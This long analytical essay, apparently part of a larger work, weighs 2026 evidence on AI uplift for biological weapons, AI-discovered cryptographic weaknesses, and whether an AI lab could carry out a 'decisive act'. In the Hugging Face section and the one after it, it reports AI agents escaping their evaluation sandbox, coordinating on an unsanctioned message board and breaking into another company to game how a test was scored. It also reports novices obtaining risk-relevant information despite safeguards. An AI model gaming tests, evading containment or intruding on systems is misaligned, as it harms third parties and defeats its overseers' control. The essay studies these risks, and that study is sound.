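The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in laboratory virology, such as working out why an experiment failed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

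While models scored lower than experts, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to help much. Once models scored higher, test results could no longer support that argument, but they also didn't show that a person with the model could do the work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people using AI on eight sets of questions and computer-based problems. Ten participants without a science background worked on the written questions, alternating between AI and only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

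*Novice Uplift?*, a critique on the blog Thinking AIdes, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, which is still poor in absolute terms. But the scoring may hide some of the ability, as it did in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. Several of the tests give credit only to someone who judges every statement in a question correctly. With five independent statements, someone who is right about each 55% of the time gets full credit on 5% of questions, and someone who is right 70% of the time gets it on 17%.

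The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants weren't getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting risk-relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

Newer tests come closer to everyday laboratory work, and models do less well on them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues based on what each laboratory had decided. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The laboratories may not always have made the best decisions, so 100% is not necessarily the right target.

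OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks that use raw data for a similar reason. Older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may be much clearer than what a researcher sees in the lab.

### Developers' trials and thresholds

Anthropic has used its own trials to decide how strictly to guard each model. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model had reached a level of biological risk called ASL-3, so it released the model with the matching safeguards. One reason was a trial in which Opus 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Such trials had been very small, some with eight to ten people.

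Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a virology trial aimed at a level above ASL-3. Biologists with PhD-level training scored about twice as high with the model as with the internet alone. In a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, experts with the model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without it, though no plan was fully workable. These experts were writing protocols, so their gains don't show how much the model would have helped them in the lab.

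Anthropic has become less certain about whether its models have reached the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached CB-2. In September, it judged the same of Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

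The November trial of Mythos 5.2 shows why the decision is hard. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for teams of experts who had 16 hours to complete a research scenario. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

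Saving 13 working days is of little use if the resulting plan wouldn't work, but it could be very useful once the model's judgement improves. The time saved doesn't indicate when that will happen. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but doubted that tests like these would predict a sudden large improvement. He also wanted Anthropic to say what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

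MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision raised the related concern that Anthropic depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. A developer that releases a new model every two months may not have time for many careful trials with people.

The thresholds matter because they determine who gets the less restricted model. Anthropic offers everyone Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biological safeguards, and lets vetted organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Nobody can enforce such an arrangement for an open-weight model. If open models trail by roughly half a year in biology, as they do on general tests, some could match Mythos 5 around the end of 2026.

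### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hands-on work. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer or had covered only short tasks. This trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques.

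Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers taught safety and basic use of AI, but provided no protocols and did not tell participants which materials to use.

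The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together they are a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
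| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The completion rate was no higher in the AI group than in the internet group. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate, the true rate with AI could plausibly have been from about 2% to 17%.

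The secondary results were more favourable to AI. People with AI access succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates for that task narrowly missed statistical significance in the whole sample (p = 0.059) but reached it among the regular attenders (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are far from independent, and so weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

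Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still probably the best single estimate of how mid-2025 models affected novices' performance.

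Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it had helped less. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### What the null result can rule out

A trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, depends on how many people succeed as well as how many take part. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of detecting. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had much less power than planned.

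The table uses the statistical power that Hong and colleagues calculated from the actual results. The middle column shows each effect on the odds as a completion rate.

| True effect of AI | Completion rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 5% or less |
| Odds of completing doubled | 12% | 36% |
| Odds of completing tripled | 17% | 73% |

If AI had doubled the odds, the trial would have had a 64% chance of missing the effect. By Bayes' rule, a result that isn't significant favours no effect over doubled odds by a factor of only about 1.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.64), and over tripled odds by about 3.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.27). The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence than these factors suggest, because the AI group did slightly worse. The trial therefore makes a large effect in mid-2025 unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

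The completion rates were lower than expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%, so people who know the work well may underestimate how hard it is for beginners.

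### How high scores and small effects can both be true

A knowledge test usually gives people one chance at each question, while Hong and colleagues' participants had eight weeks. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance each day of working out a necessary fact from the internet and a 17% chance with AI, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, and can tell when the answer is right. After 39 days, the chance of having found it is 86% without AI and 99.9% with it. The ratio between the two chances falls from more than 3 to less than 1.2, and the novice still has to do the same hands-on work either way.

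The novices also had to ask good questions and recognise bad answers. In knowledge tests, experts write the questions and include the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details are relevant. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Something similar may hold for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

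*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks, suggests that many people were only partly right to take the trial as proof that tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, protects against misuse. The study looked at the DNA assembly task, part of which is desk work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task, 56 had seemed to choose the right ones and only 12 succeeded, so nearly all the failures had appeared to happen at the bench.

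Many people had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate at the bench of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 people are counted. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers.

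The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also expect newer models to cope better with badly written questions. This is the strongest reason not to apply the trial's result to current AI, though better advice doesn't show that people would perform better in the lab. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

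Part of the delay is practical. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says that four people worked on it for more than a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small compared with a developer's budget. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, and thinks finding capable staff would be harder than finding the money.

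### Whether novices are the right people to test

There are many more novices than experts, but an expert needs much less help. If AI doubles a novice's one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance is still negligible. A trained virologist who lacks one skill could be a greater danger after a smaller uplift. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts with hands-on laboratory work of this kind. METR's author thinks such a trial would be much harder to design, because it would need a way to score research nobody has done before.

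*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated people in developing biological weapons. Its evidence is a set of examples of what models will explain, which show that the knowledge is available but not how many people would succeed with it. Hong and colleagues' participants, who also had models without safety filters, mostly failed.

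The offence premise is about an attacker that is either a project with extremely powerful AI or the AI itself. Such an attacker could hire experts or control laboratory robots, and its AI would be far more capable than the models of 2025, so trials with novices are a poor guide to what it could do. They are better evidence about the years before such AI exists, when ordinary users have AI somewhat better than today's.

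Actors capable of a biological attack may also lack a motive to carry one out. CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, considers states unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A contagious pathogen may spread back to the country that released it. That risk would do little to deter a doomsday cult, or an AI, which cannot fall ill.

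### AI that designs genomes and proteins

Chatbots mostly explain existing knowledge. Specialised models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures can propose new biological designs, so they are more relevant to CB-2 risks.

In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The researchers started from a well-studied phage with one of the smallest known genomes, used AI models to generate variations on it, and tested about 300 of the designs. Sixteen worked, and some differed considerably from any known phage.

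About 5% of the designs worked, which is enough for scientists who can test hundreds of them safely and quickly. That success rate depended on expert staff, a simple template and a host that grows overnight in a dish. The researchers had also left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the models' training data. The result shows that AI can design a working virus, but it is weak evidence that anyone could design one that is dangerous to humans.

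The next month, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a study in *Science* of one of the defences, the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether an order resembles a known hazard. They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, working entirely on computers, and found that the software missed many of the new versions. They told the software's makers before publishing. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

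The repair took months and reached the screening companies before the public knew of the gap, as in a well-run disclosure of a software flaw. The repair was incomplete, and screening helps only where suppliers use it. The researchers did not test whether the redesigned proteins would work, so nobody knows how dangerous the gap was. Still, the episode is slight evidence against the strong form of the offence premise, because the AI tools that exposed the weakness also helped defenders to close it.

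### How much depends on defence

Uplift trials measure how much AI helps attackers, but no published trial measures how much it helps the people who detect outbreaks, develop vaccines or protect buildings. Whether offence dominates depends on both, so even a very large uplift for attackers would not show that defenders must lose.

The cost comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments can afford the vaccine. A $1 billion vaccine costs 10,000 times as much as the virus in RAND's example, but only about 0.001% of a year's world output. Early in an outbreak, governments are short of time rather than money.

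Some defences, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, don't depend on a vaccine. If each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, an outbreak shrinks once measures prevent more than 60% of those infections. If masks and cleaner air each independently prevented 40%, together they would bring the average down to 0.9 (2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). They would work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones. But people need to have the masks before the outbreak and wear them properly, and a more contagious pathogen would require preventing a larger share of infections.

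AI developers and governments have started to plan for this. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes giving trusted defenders access to strong models, developing medical countermeasures faster, and improving early warning and diagnostics. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a RAND workshop that produced a similar set of measures, with preliminary roadmaps. There are few results so far. AI may speed up vaccine research a good deal, but it will probably speed up clinical trials and manufacturing less. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about approvals in 2021.

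Parry and colleagues' survey of experts and forecasters gives some idea of how much weight laboratory uplift should carry. Before learning the result of Hong and colleagues' trial, respondents gave a median probability of 0.3% that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned it, the median fell to 0.2%. It would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Respondents did not expect that result soon, since their median forecast for a repeat in 2026 was a 7% success rate with AI.

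By these estimates, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk of a disaster by much less than fivefold, because an attack also requires a motive, a workable plan and the release of the pathogen. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* likewise estimates attack risk from both an increase in the number of people able to make a pathogen and better help with planning attacks. Both sets of estimates rely on judgement because there are almost no past cases to learn from.

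A contagious pathogen probably favours the attacker in the first months of an outbreak, as it did long before AI. By late 2026, AI has given novices better knowledge, helped experts plan faster and provided an uncertain, probably modest gain in laboratory work that has likely grown since it was last measured. Whether that makes the offence premise true in biology depends mostly on how quickly countries detect an outbreak and slow it down. Countries can stockpile masks within a year, but refitting the air systems of their buildings takes much longer, and the AI widely available by the time that work is done may be several generations ahead of the models that Hong and colleagues tested.

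## What laboratories did when they held dangerous capabilities first

In 2026, a few companies held dangerous capabilities before the rest of the world. What developers and governments did then is better evidence on the means, trust and no-alternative premises than trends in AI ability, which are little help. In April, Anthropic kept its best hacking model from the public. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without permission. By December, both companies had found weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. The AI in these episodes was far weaker than the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, so the episodes show more about how people behave than about what such an AI could do.

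### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with a 244-page description of its abilities, but did not plan to sell it because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a document for a model that customers couldn't buy. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations at first, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

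Anthropic named Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among its launch partners for Project Glasswing. Google competes directly with Anthropic, and a laboratory that meant to disable its rivals would be unlikely to help one of them find its own weak points. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

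The head start was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was public by May, took over AISI's simulated company network as often as Mythos Preview had in its first test. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it also initially limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If open models trail by four to seven months, as AISI has estimated, one comparable to Mythos Preview might have become available for anyone to download between August and November. In an open letter in late August, more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

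Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if the leading actors hold back, they only delay the outcome. The episode partly supports this, since OpenAI reached a similar level within weeks despite Anthropic's restraint. But Anthropic was trying to gain time for repairs, and OpenAI later restricted its own model too. The value of the delay depends on the repairs, and maintainers of open-source software had completed only a small share of them by November.

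The US government also interrupted the distribution of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a notice that Mythos 5, which followed in June, was unavailable. It also lists a later notice that the government had lifted export controls and approved access for a set of US organisations. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly out of public view, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If the report is right, institutions can act faster than the legislative record suggests, but outsiders can't tell whether they stopped the right models.

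Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence about the means premise, because restraint was likely whatever laboratories would do with real power. AISI couldn't establish that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, so the company probably had no way to stop its rivals and gave up nothing by not trying. A laboratory that secretly planned a decisive act would also have held back at this stage, because a failed attempt would have exposed the plan.

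### The weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Its safety usually depends on a mathematical problem that no computer can solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

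Anthropic's models were already producing attacks on cryptography in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers that produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other works against a version of the very widely used cipher AES that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use.

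On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, also from an unreleased model. Three support the security of certain lattice systems, and one gives a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Such an algorithm can be a great advance without being a practical danger. As a made-up example, suppose that the old attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes n^(log₂ n). When n is 1,024, the new attack cuts the number of steps from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, but at a billion billion steps a second it would still take about 40,000 years. It would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in November that the actual algorithm does not break the US post-quantum standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

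A different set of findings caused the alarm in Washington. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

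Nobody has said which systems the weaknesses affect. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that the public can't tell whether the weaknesses only undermine a mathematical assumption or defeat a system completely. Official descriptions don't settle the question. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American ones, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. That same day, it and two other federal bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

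Both statements could be accurate if an attack is possible but very expensive. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If an attack were that expensive, an attacker would target a few valuable secrets, and ordinary bank customers would be safe for some time.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the laboratories to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied, but Reuters reported that all three had paused (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). Anthropic's work had been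 on hold since October, and Google had nearly stopped its work in November. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, let the agency see significant findings first, and make it harder for commercial users to find cryptographic weaknesses.

The companies do not mention a pause in their joint statement. They argue that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies may be right about that, but they also have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions.

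At least two laboratories held such findings at once, and VandeHei adds Google "to a lesser extent". One would expect simultaneous discovery when developers have nearly equal capabilities. If two companies each find a weakness at a random moment in the same year, the second is on average four months behind the first. The average gap between the first two discoveries falls to three months with three companies and two months with five. The real gap is unknown because the companies have kept their dates secret, and they may have found different weaknesses. Still, neither could have counted on being the only one with such a weapon, and a company that used one would have faced a rival able to retaliate with a similar weapon.

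The response counts against the premise that there is no alternative to a single decisive act. The laboratories warned the government, which told everyone to upgrade their encryption to standards that already existed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies backed the call to upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own upgrades forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators of national security systems already faced a January 1 deadline.

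This was also an unusually favourable case. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, so the defence happened to be ready when AI produced a different threat. If a new pathogen or a new kind of cyberattack defeats existing defences, a replacement may not be ready. Upgrading encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and may decrypt later.

### What it would take to stop every rival

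An AI that can break into a company or weaken a cipher gives its owner the power to cause damage, but a decisive act requires more. The project carrying it out has to stop every rival, including secret ones, and keep them from starting again. It also has to leave hospitals, banks and power stations working, or the act itself becomes a catastrophe.

Broken encryption would help with the first of these. The project could read its rivals' messages. If the weakness extended to digital signatures, it might also send them software updates that appeared to come from a trusted supplier. That might be enough to steal or erase a model. Broken encryption would not destroy chips, reach offline backups, or recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it.

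The advantage would also be brief. An attack that others noticed would push everybody towards the post-quantum standards, and two of the most important targets plan to finish moving to them by mid-2027. After that, the project would need a new weakness to exploit.

Erasing a rival's models would not stop it for long, because it could train new ones. Destroying its chips would stop it for longer, but the project would have to destroy nearly all of them. Kimi K2.5 took about 1/86 of the computing power of Grok 4, a comparable model. A developer with exactly enough chips to train Grok 4 in a given period could lose 90% of them and still train a model like Kimi K2.5 more than eight times in that period. If most recent progress comes from algorithms, as Kaplan says, the developer's surviving researchers would matter at least as much as its surviving chips.

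In 2026, no company seems to have had a means of stopping its rivals. These episodes brought laboratories a little closer to being able to harm the world, but hardly any closer to being able to police it. The lack of such a means is only weak evidence against the means premise, because Yudkowsky expected it to arrive only with AGI. The episodes are stronger evidence about the offence premise, which requires only the ability to do damage.

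Governments may come closer to being able to carry out a decisive act, and sooner, than laboratories. A state can combine knowledge of a secret weakness with courts, export controls, intelligence agencies and the power to seize equipment, and the NSA's proposed first look would give one state access to every American laboratory's findings. Such a state could stop its domestic rivals by law, without a decisive act. Stopping foreign rivals would still be difficult, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials already worry that China could steal the research.

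### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability left the evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and July 13. METR found that about 700 joined the attack.

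OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The difference matters little to Hugging Face, but it matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have removed that incentive. METR based its conclusions on only six days at OpenAI by two of its staff and Greenblatt, a contractor for METR, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

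OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers without permission, for the sake of a test score. A laboratory attempting a decisive act would probably need at least as many agents. It would have to let them work for days with little supervision and give them permission to carry out such break-ins.

The more agents there are, the harder it is to guarantee that all of them obey. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of disobeying, at least one would disobey about 70% of the time. In the actual incident more than half took part, so their decisions were far from independent. Agents that share a model share its tendencies, and these agents could also influence one another on the message board. This weakens the safeguard of having some copies of an AI watch the others.

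The trust premise requires an AI to complete the decisive act and do nothing else, and these agents failed the second requirement. They pushed hard to succeed at their task, and an AI that did the same when assigned a decisive act might well complete it, but it would also have to do nothing beyond the act. The evaluation probably made the agents' behavior worse by rewarding hacking, and a decisive act carried out by hacking would reward it too.

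According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported cases like OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that some of the organisations that AI models broke into that summer never noticed. METR wants developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the worst ones to learn which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced those motives.

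### Why METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR's October review of that estimate, which covered Anthropic's models as of July, is probably the most important document on the trust premise. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

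The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement. In simplified form, the risk is

chance that the AI has harmful aims × chance that it could then cause a catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that the first number is 20% and the second is 1%. The risk is their product, 0.2%, which many people would call low. But an AI strong enough to stop every rival project would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe, so the second number would be close to 100%. The risk would then rise to nearly 20% without any change in the AI's aims.

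A decisive act therefore removes the main reason for thinking that today's models are safe. Yudkowsky made the same argument in the abstract when he said that no weak system could carry out such an act. METR's review gives the argument some empirical support, because METR had access to internal evidence, looked for other grounds for confidence, and found them insufficient. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

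METR found that nobody could confidently rule out harmful aims in Anthropic's models, though it did not find that the models have such aims. Better methods could change this, and automated researchers have already reduced several kinds of bad behaviour in small models. A company can release a model cautiously as an ordinary product and correct what goes wrong. An act that gets only one attempt cannot be corrected in this way, so uncertainty alone is a strong reason not to try it.

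### What the accord and the laws require

The best-known attempt at a slower route is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require them to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

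That is a fair description of what the accord requires, but the accord may come to matter more. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. In December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, invoked the accord when he urged the laboratories to act responsibly over the cryptographic findings. Officials can use a public promise to pressure a company even if no court will enforce it.

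State laws bind companies, but mostly require them to publish and report. The Paypers, a payments news site, described New York's and California's rules in November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law when the state adopted it in July.

| Measure | Force | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits, board oversight |
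| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| NSA pause on cryptography | A request, according to press reports | Stop most research on breaking encryption |

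None of these laws, as described, requires a developer to stop training a dangerous model. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI took in that much every 26 minutes at its late-2025 revenue of about $20 billion a year. The duty to report is probably more useful than the fine, because a government that learns of an incident within three days can respond in time.

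The timetable is a larger problem. The first audits under the Illinois law come about 18 months after its signing. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, and the auditors will examine models with horizons 32 times as long as when the law was signed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

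Regulators with existing powers have moved faster. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards. Although a lawsuit comes after the harm, the risk of being sued gives every developer a reason to contain its agents better.

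### Pacing and antitrust law

Several people at the leading laboratories want to slow down, or at least coordinate the pace, but a company that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors. If one of three equally advanced developers stops for six months while the others continue at the current pace, the others' time horizons will end up 3.2 times as long as its own. If all three stop, none will fall behind the others.

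Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research, but it seems less likely to satisfy their lawyers if all the leading developers plan to stop training at once.

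The pause in cryptography research suggests a way around the obstacle. The NSA reportedly asked the companies to stop, so they did not need an agreement with one another. Three competitors appear to have halted the same kind of work within a few months. Critch's opponents had doubted that anything like this was possible, but Yudkowsky's challenge was about getting governments to impose a ban, and the NSA has so far only made a request.

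The request to pause code-breaking work was also much easier to accept than a general pause would be, because code-breaking brings the companies little revenue, while better general models bring in nearly all of it. The pause also does not stop models' code-breaking ability from growing, since a model that improves at mathematics will probably also improve at finding weaknesses in ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with such attacks, but those safeguards do not cover open-weight models or laboratories abroad. The NSA can ask a foreign developer to pause but has little power to make it comply.
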